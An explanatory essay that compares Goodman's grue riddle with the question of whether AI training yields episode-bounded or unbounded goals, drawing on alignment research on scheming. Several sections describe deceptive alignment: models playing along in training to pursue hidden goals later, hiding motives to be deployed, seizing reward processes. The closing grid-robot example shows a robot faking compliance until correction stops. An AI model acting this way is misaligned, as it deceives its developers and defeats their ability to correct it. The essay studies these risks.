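# Goodman's grue puzzle and the time horizon of learned goals

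## What is the grue puzzle, and what is an episode-bounded goal?

The new riddle of induction is a puzzle about how past observations support predictions. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman published a first version in *A Query on Confirmation* (1946) and gave it its famous form, with emeralds and the invented colour word "grue", in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Any finite run of observations fits many general claims, some of which lead to different predictions about what comes next. Goodman asked why people treat the observations as evidence for some of these claims and not others.

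A similar question comes up in training AI systems. Developers often train a system in separate stretches called episodes and score its behavior in each one. A system that scores well might have learned the goal of scoring well until the current episode ends, or the goal of scoring well forever. Either goal could produce the same behavior throughout training. This raises the question of whether "until the episode ends" is to "forever" as grue is to green.

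### The emeralds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents the puzzle through a gemologist who records where and when each emerald was found, and its colour. Every emerald recorded up to a certain time *t* is green, so the gemologist concludes that all emeralds are green and expects the next one to be green.

Now bring in a new predicate, that is, a new expression that is true of some things and false of others. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. With *E* for "examined before *t*":

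$$\text{grue}(x) \iff \big(E(x) \wedge \text{green}(x)\big) \vee \big(\neg E(x) \wedge \text{blue}(x)\big)$$

Whether something is grue depends on its colour and on when someone first looks at it, so a stone doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A blue emerald that a miner digs up after *t* was both blue and grue the whole time it was in the ground.

The gemologist examined every emerald in the notebook before *t* and found it green, so every one is also grue. Next to each line that reads "this emerald is green", the gemologist can write "this emerald is grue", and given the dates the two lines are equivalent. If a thousand green emeralds support "all emeralds are green", then the same thousand stones, which are also grue, support "all emeralds are grue" just as well. But for an emerald that nobody examines until after *t*, the first generalization implies that it will be green, while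 the second implies that it will be grue, which for such a stone means blue.

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, compares the arguments about green and grue and draws the absurd conclusion that the same thousand observations would be good evidence both that the next emerald is green and that it is blue. Either the argument about green is also flawed, in which case we must give up induction altogether, or there is a relevant difference between the two arguments that we need to find. Anyone can create unlimited other rivals to green by choosing a different time or pair of colours.

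Goodman's puzzle differs from the older problem of induction, which comes from David Hume. Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume looked for the reasoning behind that expectation and found none. Pure logic does not supply it, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience does not supply it either, because every argument from experience already relies on the assumption that the future will be like the past, so using one to support that assumption would be circular. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. Hume attributed the inference to custom, or habit.

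Goodman's puzzle remains even if we grant the Uniformity Principle, because the principle doesn't specify in what respect the future will resemble the past. If the new emeralds found after *t* are green, emeralds have gone on being green but not grue. If the new ones are blue, emeralds have gone on being grue but not green. "The future will be like the past" is compatible with both outcomes, and Speaks remarks that assuming uniformity seems only to make the problem worse. Habit doesn't solve the puzzle either, since every past emerald was as grue as it was green, yet nobody has formed the habit of expecting grue ones. Hume asked what justifies extending a past pattern. Goodman thought that nobody could meet this demand or needed to, and asked instead which patterns deserve extending.

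Ordinary words can show the contrast too. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is. Both inferences generalize from an instance and have the same grammatical form, so form cannot explain the difference. Goodman calls a predicate *projectible* when its observed instances support the claim that it holds of unobserved cases. "Green" seems to be projectible and "grue" does not, and the riddle is to explain why.

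Goodman showed that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. A speaker who starts with "grue" and a partner word can define "green" with the same mention of *t*. Goodman instead chose between the predicates by how often people had used each one to make predictions in the past.

The main example in Goodman's 1946 paper is a bowl of marbles. Someone draws one marble a day for ninety-nine days up to VE Day, the end of the Second World War in Europe, and every marble is red. The rival predicate is true of marbles that are drawn by VE Day and red, and of marbles that are drawn later and not red. It is true of all ninety-nine marbles, but if it is also true of the hundredth, that marble is not red. Goodman then points out that the date is inessential, because one can name the hundredth marble as the exception instead. A grue-like predicate needs a boundary between the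 cases seen and the cases to come, but that boundary need not be a date.

In the formal theories of confirmation that Goodman was criticizing, how much a record supported a prediction also depended on how someone divided the record into units. Suppose a machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, we predict "not red, not red, red" for the next three. If the unit is a single toss, the observed frequencies give this prediction a support of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27, about 15%. If the unit is a group of three tosses, all thirty-two groups so far have shown exactly that pattern, so the theories give the same prediction a support of 1 from the same tosses.

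### Episodes, reward and updates

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results with *rewards*. The system's *policy* assigns a probability to each action it could take in each situation. In current AI systems, the policy is a neural network, and its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. An *episode*, in the textbook sense, is a sequence of situations, actions and rewards from a starting state to a final one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that works through a series of episodes. Its reward in each episode is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a separate model that rates the work.

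Training then adjusts the parameters so that whatever led to reward becomes more likely. The simplest rule of this kind has the name REINFORCE, and it follows the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters along which expected reward rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G_0 \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_k \mid S_k) \right]$$

Here θ denotes the parameters, *J* the expected reward per episode, and π(*A*ₖ | *S*ₖ) the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step *k*. *G*₀ is the *return*, the total reward from the first step of the episode to the last, *T*. Many versions give later rewards somewhat less weight. Each term in the sum is the adjustment that would make one of those actions more probable, and the return multiplies every term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this version reinforces every action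 in the episode in proportion to the same return.

So if the coding agent takes forty steps and the tests pass, all forty steps become more likely, including the ones that contributed nothing. A negative return makes them all less likely. Any single update is therefore noisy, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that averaging over many episodes makes the improvement progressively more accurate.

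The return stops at step *T*, so any effects an action has after that don't enter the calculation. The formula contains actions, situations and rewards, but no goals. Saying that a trained system has a goal means that its choices steer toward some outcome across many different situations, and an update can strengthen that steering only through the actions the steering produced.

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of a model that developers train to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could learn exactly that goal, or it could learn to maximize gold coins over all time, which might also earn plenty of reward. The ten-minute goal is *episode-bounded*, meaning that it gives no weight to anything after the current episode ends. The all-time goal concerns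 the same kind of outcome but is *unbounded*, meaning that it has no end point. Carlsmith offers humans as a precedent. Evolution has run for only a few billion years and cannot have selected anyone for effects a trillion years away, yet some people aim at the very distant future.

### Which stretch of time is the episode?

The definition of a bounded goal leans on the word "episode", and Carlsmith separates two things that the word can mean.

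The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023, this period can last at most six months, because no update could have responded to anything later, and it may be much shorter. The update must also come after the event it responds to. For example, the coins fall within the episode if they arrive and an update then reflects how many there were. Carlsmith does not extend the episode to cover coins that a supervisor only predicts and rewards immediately.

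The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that developers call an episode and give reward at the end of, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. It often matches the period whose consequences affect training, because developers tend to choose units where the environment resets after each one and actions in one have no obvious influence on the next. But calling a unit an episode does not prevent later consequences from affecting training.

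Carlsmith's example is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Each day, an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself (defect) or give 10 units to the next day's agent (cooperate). The developers call each day an episode. Defecting always gets the agent 1 more unit that day, 11 instead of 10 if the previous day's agent cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if it defected. But over many days, an agent that always cooperates gets 10 units a day after the first day, while one that always defects gets 1.

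What the agent learns depends on the training algorithm. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test of this type, in which an agent plays each round against its past self and the algorithm is supposed to count only the present reward. Plain learning algorithms produced defection, as intended. Adding population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, could produce cooperation. A learner that has given up present reward to get more in later rounds scores higher when the learners are compared.

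Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, sometimes failed the test as well. In the five runs that Carlsmith reprints, three agents learned to defect and two cooperated almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith's explanation is that an agent in the habit of cooperating is mostly in rounds that follow cooperation, so the reward carried over from the previous round inflates its estimate of the reward from cooperating. All these runs treated one round as the intuitive episode. That matched the incentivized episode for the plain learners, but for the cooperators, training created an incentive that extended beyond one round, so the intuitive episode was too short.

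Krueger and colleagues also tried to remove the pressure by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in a more elaborate simulation of content recommendation.

One continuous transcript can also contain two episodes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, and gives the example of a model that completes a task and then has to confess whether it cheated. If the confession is rewarded separately, the task and the confession are different episodes.

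For a bounded goal, the incentivized episode is the one that matters, because the question is what training puts pressure on. Carlsmith concedes that a precise definition might get tricky. A version of the chapter appeared on the Alignment Forum, where a reader objected that the concept is confused and that some outcomes it excludes by definition may just be rare. The rough idea is enough to state the comparison.

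### Lining up the two cases

The mapping below is neither Goodman's nor Carlsmith's. It is a proposal, and it may turn out to fit badly.

| Goodman's puzzle | Training in episodes |
|---|---|
| The emeralds examined before *t* | The training record: all the situations, actions and rewards that shaped the parameters |
| Green | Reward forever (the unbounded goal) |
| Grue | Reward until the episode ends (the episode-bounded goal) |
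| The next emerald, first examined after *t* | The first situation in which the two goals recommend different acts |

The bounded goal is in grue's row because its description also includes a boundary where something changes. Grue switches from green to blue, and the bounded goal switches from pursuit to indifference. In the last row's example, the coding agent can leave a note that will help it score higher on later tasks, but writing the note takes a few steps and slightly lowers its score on this one. Only the unbounded goal can favour writing the note, and it does so if the later gain is large enough.

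An emerald in the ground already has a colour, and when somebody digs it up, one of the two hypotheses turns out false. A goal is not a hypothesis about the world, and there is no fact about how reward continues after the episode for the system to get right or wrong. But we can be right or wrong when we predict which goal training has produced. An answer to Goodman on which careful reasoners should project green therefore helps us predict the goal only if the learning process has a matching bias.

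The horizon matters for safety because a system that doesn't care what happens after the episode has no reason to give up reward now for influence later. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026), it gains nothing by hiding its motives so that developers will deploy it, which should make it easier to catch. Such a system could still be dangerous. Carlsmith expects that a system that seeks reward within the episode may try to seize control of the reward process, and Redwood Research adds that a takeover becomes a more plausible strategy if the system regards its whole deployment as a single episode.

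Nobody has settled which of the two goals to expect. For near-future systems that pursue reward, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* tentatively gives a 55% chance that they pursue reward within the episode and a 45% chance that they pursue reward beyond it. The second category includes the unbounded goal.

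## Who says that a goal without an end point is the natural one to learn?

People who expect training to produce unbounded goals tend to argue that such goals are simpler, or that a goal has no end point unless something adds one. Those who expect bounded goals tend to point out that training never directly rewards concern for later episodes and sometimes penalizes it.

Some training setups encourage goals that reach across episodes, such as those where an agent's actions have permanent consequences from one episode to the next, or where the task requires planning between episodes. Population-based training had a similar effect in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. It is much less clear why such a goal would arise when each update responds only to the current episode.

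### Discounting past the boundary

An early argument about this took place in the comments on Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 10 September 2019. The post is about an AI that only answers questions. Developers train it by comparing some of its answers with correct answers it could not have influenced, and they want it to care only about its error on the current question. Dai listed the possibility that training might give it a different goal as an unsolved problem.

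A commenter called Ofer described a learning method that, run for long enough, should produce a model that succeeds in every future episode. After each episode, the method leaves the model alone if it succeeded and randomizes all its parameters if it failed, so any model that would ever fail is eventually replaced. Dai replied that gradient descent doesn't work like this. It adjusts the parameters in small steps that each improve the current score, and these steps lead away from any model that does worse now in order to do better later. Ofer agreed, and in November 2019 added a note withdrawing the argument as it applied to common practical algorithms.

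The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, thought that ordinary training could still go wrong. Even if training doesn't reward agents for looking past the episode, agents that do so might be "simpler/more natural/easier to find". The inductive biases of training, the factors that lead it to one solution over others that fit the data equally well, would then favour them. Dai doubted this because a model probably has some parameters that control how farsighted it is, such as its planning horizon. If farsightedness lowers the model's score on the current episode at all, reducing those parameters slightly raises the score, so training keeps reducing them until the model cares only about that episode.

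Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning doesn't usually have a parameter of that kind for later episodes. It has a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *k*, so later rewards count for less. This discounting applies from step to step and stops when the episode ends. Hubinger thought the natural generalization is for an agent to keep using something like its discount factor past this artificial boundary, especially in the real world, where its actions in one episode can influence the next.

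If *N* steps remain in the episode and *r*ₖ is the reward *k* steps from now, the two ways of valuing the future are:

$$V_{\text{bounded}} = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k r_k \qquad\qquad V_{\text{extended}} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k$$

Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.99, an episode lasts a hundred steps, and every step brings a reward of 1, including the steps after the episode. At the first step, the rewards inside the episode are worth about 63 and all later rewards are worth about 37. At the last step, the current reward is worth 1 and all later rewards are worth 99. So an agent that applies the same discounting to rewards after the episode is most likely to neglect its task near the episode's end. Its goal has no end point, but is still far from wanting gold coins over all time, because a reward 460 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of a reward now.

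Dai had in mind the question-answering system, which may have no steps within an episode. The easiest way for such a system to look ahead would be to use a separate discount factor between episodes or a fixed horizon, and training would remove either. Dai asked why the discount factor within the episode shouldn't also be set to zero for Hubinger's agents.

An agent that has to plan over a hundred steps would do badly if it ignored every reward except the immediate one. Training has to preserve its concern for the hundredth step while removing its concern for the hundred-and-first, and a single setting for farsightedness can't do both. The agent also needs an internal mechanism that responds to the boundary between episodes. If it never gets different feedback for behaving differently across episodes, it has no more reason to develop that mechanism than to develop a response to some random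 feature of its input. Neither side raised these points in the exchange, but they suggest that Dai's argument works for the question-answerer and is weaker for the planner.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented on Dai's post that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best performance within each episode. We can infer from this what training optimizes, but not which goal the trained model has.

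### Stamps until midnight

Developers might reward an AI at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. The AI could learn to want as many stamps as possible, or as many as possible by 11:59 tonight. The second goal has to specify a deadline, so the first is simpler. According to the simplicity argument, if training tends to find simple solutions, it should tend to find the goal without a deadline. The same tendency would explain why an AI trained to follow instructions might learn to be obedient in general, instead of learning one rule for requests for poems and another for questions.

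How much simpler the unbounded goal is, and whether that is enough to matter, are separate questions. People in this debate also use "simple" to describe the change to the network that produces a goal, rather than the goal itself. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, for example, Hubinger (2022) described turning a model's existing goals into long-term ones as a "really short and simple modification" for training to make.

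The argument concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training because this helps it achieve some other goal later. Suppose developers want a robot to go to corner A of a small grid, but its goal is to reach corner B. They run it five times and can adjust it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. The second plan makes sense only if the robot's goal covers all five runs, because a robot whose goal covers only the current run would go straight to B.

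Hubinger imagined a model that has picked up rough goals early in training, such as getting gold coins, and has then learned a lot about what its developers want. Its goals don't quite match what earns reward. Training could correct them piece by piece, which would take many steps, or it could extend the goal from gold coins in the next episode to gold coins forever. The model would then work out that, for now, it should do exactly what training rewards, so it would immediately perform as well as its understanding allowed.

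Elsewhere in the talk, Hubinger did compare the complexity of different goals, but only the simplest long-term goal of any kind against a complete specification of what the developers want. Hubinger judged the long-term goal simpler because it could leave that specification out. We can't infer from this whether "gold coins forever" is simpler than "gold coins in this episode". Hubinger granted that a deceptive model is slower because it has to do extra reasoning, and that researchers don't understand the inductive biases of machine learning very well, but still guessed that, overall, training favours deceptive models by default.

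### Can small steps lengthen a goal?

Wheaton rejected this conclusion in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. The essay develops an argument that Wheaton had posted as DavidW in February 2023, in *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment*. Much of the argument depends on the fact that each gradient descent update improves performance only on the current batch of training data and doesn't account for later episodes.

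Wheaton argues that during *pretraining*, when a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, the model gains nothing from predicting one word worse in order to predict a later one better. A goal with a slightly longer horizon would therefore only distract it. Deception might benefit a model that had both a very long-term goal and situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is in training and of how training works. But a model with neither gains nothing from acquiring a little of just one, so the updates shouldn't lead toward either. The horizon would also have to be very long, because pretraining covers a large part of the internet, and a model waiting for its developers to stop correcting it would have to wait through all of that and much of the later training.

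This argument is weaker if the model acquires situational awareness for some other reason. Hubinger had argued that a model needs to know how training works to predict machine learning papers well, and needs to know something about its own situation to act in the world. If it does gain awareness this way, Wheaton has to rely on the claim that lengthening a goal slightly isn't enough to make deception worthwhile.

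Carlsmith has a similar doubt, and gives the example of a model with a short-term drive to satisfy its curiosity. Extending the drive's time horizon slightly may not lead the model to play along with training, since it may still expect its developers to modify it before the longer period ends. Removing the time limit might, but training may not be able to get there in small steps that each improve the score. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to the connection strengths in his brain seems likely to make him devote himself to the distant future.

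But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out. People once thought eyes couldn't evolve through small improvements, and a network has so many parameters that training may find paths nobody would think of. An easier route is also possible, where a long-term drive arises by chance among many others and training strengthens it because it happens to improve performance.

Wheaton argues that, in the later stage of training, rewarding a model for what happens in another episode would just make the episode longer. Developers who wanted a goal that spans years would probably need years of data, and it would be hard to work out which early actions led to the result. They would start with shorter tasks, and in the meantime the model could learn what they want.

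This is a good reason to doubt that training will select for a long horizon. It is a weaker objection to the stamp collector argument, which doesn't require training to lengthen the horizon. If the first goal the system learns has no deadline, and no episode gives it a reason to sacrifice stamps today, there may be nothing for an update to correct. Wheaton must also claim that the system starts with a short horizon, or that a long one usually hurts performance in practice.

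### Five minutes for a maths problem

Carlsmith argues that goals have no time limit by default. Suppose developers give a model five minutes to solve each maths problem. "Solve the problem I've been given" seems like a natural goal for it to learn. The limit determines how long the model can work, but the model may still care after five minutes whether the problem gets solved. Making it stop caring then would take extra work, and developers may not know how to do it. In some cases they may not want to, because they want the model to pursue long-term goals.

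The same example also illustrates the case against this view. Suppose the model works out that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter would get a poor score, and the update would make such letters less likely. Even a model that never goes this far may waste effort on consequences that don't affect its reward.

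Developers can also look for unbounded goals and train against them. Carlsmith suggests offering a model the chance to give up some gold coins in the current episode for more coins later, and penalizing it if it accepts. This should work best before the model has situational awareness. Afterwards, a model that wants coins forever might turn down the offer to hide its goal, so a refusal would no longer distinguish it from a model that only wants coins in the current episode. Carlsmith is unsure whether such training would be thorough enough to remove unbounded goals reliably.

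The argument that time limits take extra work also applies only to goals about outcomes, such as coins or reward. As Carlsmith notes, a model can be indifferent to what happens after the episode without having any concept of an episode. It might care that its answer is honest and not care what the answer leads to. That goal needs no added time limit. Carlsmith adds that models may not measure time by the calendar, and counts this as a reason to expect goals that run past the episode.

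A model might also extend its goals by thinking about them. Training might first produce a jumble of habits and impulses that favour gold coins, which is enough to do well. The model might later reflect on these and decide that it really wants as many gold coins as possible over all time. Some people came to care about the very distant future in a similar way, through moral philosophy. The model might also come to see the line between episodes as arbitrary.

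Carlsmith doubts that people are good evidence here. Many people show little interest in systematizing their goals and are no worse at other difficult thinking, so an AI may not need to systematize its goals either. If it does, it might still settle on a short-term goal, as many reflective people do, particularly if most of its original impulses were about things within the episode.

### When the goal is reward itself

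Most of these examples are about coins, stamps or maths problems, but for a system that wants reward, the claims about simplicity and naturalness can favour the bounded goal. Redwood Research describes wanting high reward on the current episode, along with some related aims, as "simple goals that generalize well across training". These goals don't require the model to reason about anything that doesn't help its performance, which is a reason to doubt that training would produce a model that seeks reward as a means to some distant end. This isn't a direct comparison between wanting reward now and wanting it forever, though a model that wants reward forever may also spend time on reasoning that brings no reward in the current episode.

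Maximizing reward also arguably doesn't extend very naturally to larger scales, because reward is a score for a particular piece of work. Gold coins, by contrast, can keep piling up after people stop counting them.

Language models learn from text that often refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers may then train the model to have a consistent character across conversations. A model with this view of itself could take "my reward" to include the reward of every copy with the same parameters. Its goal would then extend beyond the episode because its definition of itself includes those copies, even without a separate preference about time.

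Training could correct this if episodes affected each other. For example, several copies of a model might work on the same code, with a separate reward for each copy's part. A copy that neglected its own part to help the others would score lower. Much current training keeps episodes apart, so this pressure may be weak or absent. It should become stronger if developers train more models together.

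### What "simple" and "natural" take for granted

The arguments about training pressure concern evidence. If the model writes a letter when it should be solving a problem, the two goals have led to different actions, and the update counts against one of them. This is like examining an emerald after *t* in Goodman's puzzle. If the emerald turns out to be green, we can learn from it without a theory of which predicates are projectible.

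The claim that the unbounded goal is simpler is meant to decide between goals that fit the training record equally well. The stamp collector's goal seems simpler without a deadline because English has a short word for stamps. Suppose a *tamp* is a stamp that the collector gets before today's deadline. For a system that has tamps as a basic concept, "as many tamps as possible" is the short description, and the unbounded goal needs an extra clause about stamps that arrive later. So the argument assumes that the system's basic concept is the stamp and not the tamp. This is the same kind of assumption as taking "green" to be basic and "grue" to be constructed, and Goodman's riddle is the problem of justifying it.

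The word "natural" raises the same problem. In the comments on Dai's post, Hubinger said the natural generalization is to keep discounting past the boundary. But an agent that stops at the boundary has also generalized from its training, because it treats each new episode as it treated all the earlier ones. Calling either continuation natural amounts to saying which pattern should be extended. Carlsmith's claim that goals have no time limits by default also needs an account of what counts as the default and what counts as an addition.

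Hubinger and Carlsmith are predicting what a particular kind of network will learn, and don't present their claims as answers to Goodman. On this reading, a "simpler" goal is one that is easier for that network to represent or to reach in training, and experiments could test whether a goal without an end point is simpler in this sense. A shorter description in English is only weak evidence that it is.

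Even the arguments from training pressure rely on some generalization. Suppose developers repeatedly offer a model the chance to give up one coin now for five later, and penalize it each time it accepts. It might learn to care only about the current episode. Or it might learn to refuse offers of about that size, but still give up one coin now for a million later.

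## Do the bounded and the unbounded goal fit the same training record?

Every emerald examined before *t* and found green is also grue. If the comparison with goals holds, wanting reward until the episode ends and wanting reward forever should both fit everything that happened in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as the goals consistent with the training rewards, and assumes that a trained agent learns one of them. Whether the set contains both goals depends on whether the agent could, during training, affect its reward in later episodes.

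### Two sums and a constant

Number the episodes from 1 to *N*. An endless series of rewards could add up to infinity, so let *N* be very large but finite. Write *R*ᵢ for the total reward in episode *i*, and suppose that an agent in episode *i* is choosing an act *a*. The two goals value the act as follows:

$$V_{\text{bounded}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid a] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{unbounded}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid a] + \sum_{j=i+1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[R_j \mid a]$$

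Now suppose that nothing the agent does in this episode affects its reward in later ones. The sum on the right is then the same number for every act. Call it *C*:

$$V_{\text{unbounded}}(a) = V_{\text{bounded}}(a) + C$$

Adding the same number to every option doesn't change which option is best, or by how much. For example, suppose a coding agent expects a reward of 8 from a careful fix and 5 from a quick one, and has 999 episodes left after this one, which will bring an average of 6 each whatever it does now. An agent with the bounded goal compares 8 with 5, and one with the unbounded goal compares 6,002 with 5,999, so both prefer the careful fix by a margin of 3.

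The same is true of a goal that covers the next ten episodes, or the next five hundred. Each adds a different constant, so the record fits as many horizons as there are episodes left. Similarly, in Goodman's puzzle, each choice of *t* gives a different rival to green.

Two goals can also fit the same training record within a single episode. Redwood Research considers an agent that cares only about the return on its current action, not about the episode as a whole. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode has the same return, and this agent behaves exactly like one that wants reward on the episode. Developers could separate the two by adding a different approval score to each action.

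The bounded and unbounded goals agree if episodes are independent, but they can also agree when episodes affect each other. If an act gains 3 points now and loses 2 later, it is worth doing under both goals. The goals rank two acts in opposite orders only when the later effect outweighs the present one. If two acts earn exactly the same now, they are equally good under the bounded goal but may not be under the unbounded one. A model with the unbounded goal might therefore leave a useful note for later episodes whenever doing so doesn't reduce its current reward. Someone reading the transcripts could take the note as a clue to the model's goal, but training wouldn't discourage it, because the reward is the same with or without it.

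The agent's beliefs matter as well as its environment. Carlsmith gives two reasons why wanting gold coins over all time might perform as well as wanting them only within the episode: the model may not know that other episodes exist, or training may offer few chances to trade coins now for coins later. A model that doesn't know about later episodes won't give up coins now to get more in them, even when training allows that trade.

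Two goals that lead to the same acts may still earn slightly different rewards, because a network has to work out what to do, and one goal may make this easier. Carlsmith suggests that the all-time goal might be simpler in a way that frees up resources for collecting coins. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* lists a pressure toward speed that works against the all-time goal, by penalizing reasoning about later episodes when it changes nothing in this one. Nobody knows how large either effect is. Green and grue don't differ in this way, because every emerald in the notebook fits both equally well.

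Strictly speaking, later rewards depend on present actions in any training that changes the model, even when developers reset the environment between episodes. The parameter updates persist, so what the model does now affects how its next version behaves and what reward that version gets. This makes a large difference, but only if the model has learned that the updates happen.

### A button that costs ten points in the next episode

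*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post about building agents that don't give up present reward for future reward, describes an environment with one button. If the agent presses the button, it gets 1 point in this episode and loses 10 in the next. If it doesn't, nothing happens.

| Act | Reward now | Effect on the next episode | Value to the bounded goal | Value to the unbounded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
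| Press | 1 | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pressing serves the bounded goal, and refraining serves the unbounded one. One commenter found it very strange for an action to change the reward in a later episode. The reply was that the example deliberately makes the episodes dependent, because this can reveal a concern for the future that would otherwise stay hidden.

If each update uses the reward from only one episode, training teaches the agent to press. This happens even though an agent that always refrains gets 0 in every episode, while one that always presses gets −9 in every episode after the first. Suppose that the agent starts out pressing at random half the time. When it presses, its reward for the episode is 1 if it refrained last time and −9 if it pressed last time, for an average of −4. When it refrains, its reward is 0 or −10, for an average of −5. The penalty from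 the previous episode lowers both averages equally, so pressing is still 1 point better, and training makes it more likely until the agent presses every time.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a sacrifice must be reinforced overall if it brings more reward overall. Some training algorithms reinforce only what increases reward within the episode, though population-based training and Q-learning can be exceptions.

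With the simpler algorithms, a model that has the unbounded goal and knows nothing about updates will refrain from pressing and score a point less than it could have, so training will push it toward pressing. A model with the bounded goal already presses. A record with enough of these episodes therefore fits the bounded goal but not the unbounded one.

No emerald examined before *t* can distinguish green from grue, because the definition of grue makes every such emerald either both or neither. Grue's boundary lies between the examined stones and the rest, so all the evidence is on one side of it, but the bounded goal's boundary lies between this episode and the next, and the training record includes many episodes. During training, the model also chooses whether to sacrifice later reward, and an update can respond to that choice. Training can therefore include situations in which the bounded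 and unbounded goals lead to different acts.

### What a trade-off can reveal

Carlsmith proposes offering a model fewer gold coins now in exchange for more later, and penalizing it if it accepts. This works in the same way as the button, because when the model gets such an offer, pursuing coins over all time no longer leads to reward on the episode. How much we can learn depends on the size of the offer.

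Suppose a model gives the next episode a weight of *w*, where 0 means that the next episode doesn't count at all and 1 means that it counts as much as the current one. Pressing the button is worth 1 − 10*w*, so the model presses if *w* is below 0.1. A perfect record of pressing therefore doesn't show that *w* is zero. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers the limit to 0.001, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. A very small weight may never matter in ordinary work, but it could if the model found a way to gain an enormous reward later.

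Economists have a similar problem when they try to infer how patient people are. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from the known result that choices alone don't reveal a person's discount factor. For any factor of at least 0 and below 1, some set of preferences about the present explains the same choices. Researchers therefore often assume a plausible value, such as 0.95.

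A common remedy is to look for something that changes future payoffs and leaves present ones alone. One study of game consoles, for example, used differences in the expected quality of future releases. Abbring and Daljord show that this narrows down the possible discount factors but doesn't always leave just one. To see how this can happen, imagine an act that brings 10 points in the next episode and loses 10 in the episode after that. With a discount factor of β between episodes, it is worth:

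$$10\beta - 10\beta^2$$

An agent that would give up exactly 1.6 points for this offer could have a discount factor of 0.2 or 0.8. An agent that cares only about the present would give up nothing, and so would one that cares equally about every episode. We therefore can't use this offer to distinguish the bounded goal from the unbounded one, even though it concerns the future.

Offers that affect only the next episode also can't show how much an agent cares about later ones. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models (2025)* considers people who discount everything after the present by a factor β, and also by a factor δ for each period of delay. Choices that affect only the next period reveal the product of β and δ, but not their separate values. Suppose the product is 0.05. One agent gives 5% weight to the next episode, 0.25% to the one after that, and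 so on, so all later episodes together count for about a twentieth as much as the current one. Another gives 5% weight to every later episode, however distant, so the next thousand together count for fifty times as much as the current one. Both agents press the button, so developers would need offers with longer delays to tell them apart.

All of this assumes that we know what the agent wants and are unsure only about the horizon. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that an agent might refrain from pressing the button because its goal is not to press it, without caring about the next episode. For any sequence of actions, we can find some short-sighted goal that fits. The comparison between reward now and reward forever avoids this problem by assuming that the agent wants reward, but a real network may have a different goal.

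Even an agent that wants only present reward might refrain from pressing the button. It may reason that the agent in the previous episode thought the same way it does, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too. It would then give up 1 point but avoid losing 10. The agent may also be unsure which episode it is in. If the button took 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000, an agent that thought it had more than a 10% chance of being one of them would expect to lose points by pressing. Another commenter on the post expects current training methods to discourage reward-seeking agents from cooperating like this, if training includes similar situations. The average rewards for the button support this expectation, because pressing earns 1 point more whatever the agent's predecessor did.

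These complications make it harder for people to infer a goal from behavior, but training does not involve this inference. It reinforces pressing regardless of the model's reason, and a model with an unbounded goal can have a good reason to press.

### When the model knows about the updates

The robot on the grid shows how this can happen. It knows that its developers want it at corner A, and that they can correct its goal only after the first and second of its five runs.

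| What the robot wants | Two training runs | Three later runs | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach B in the current run | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| To reach B in as many runs as possible | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |
| To reach A | A, A | A, A, A | 0 |

The robot that wants B in the current run reveals its goal immediately, but the one that wants B in as many runs as possible waits, so its training record is identical to that of a robot that wants A.

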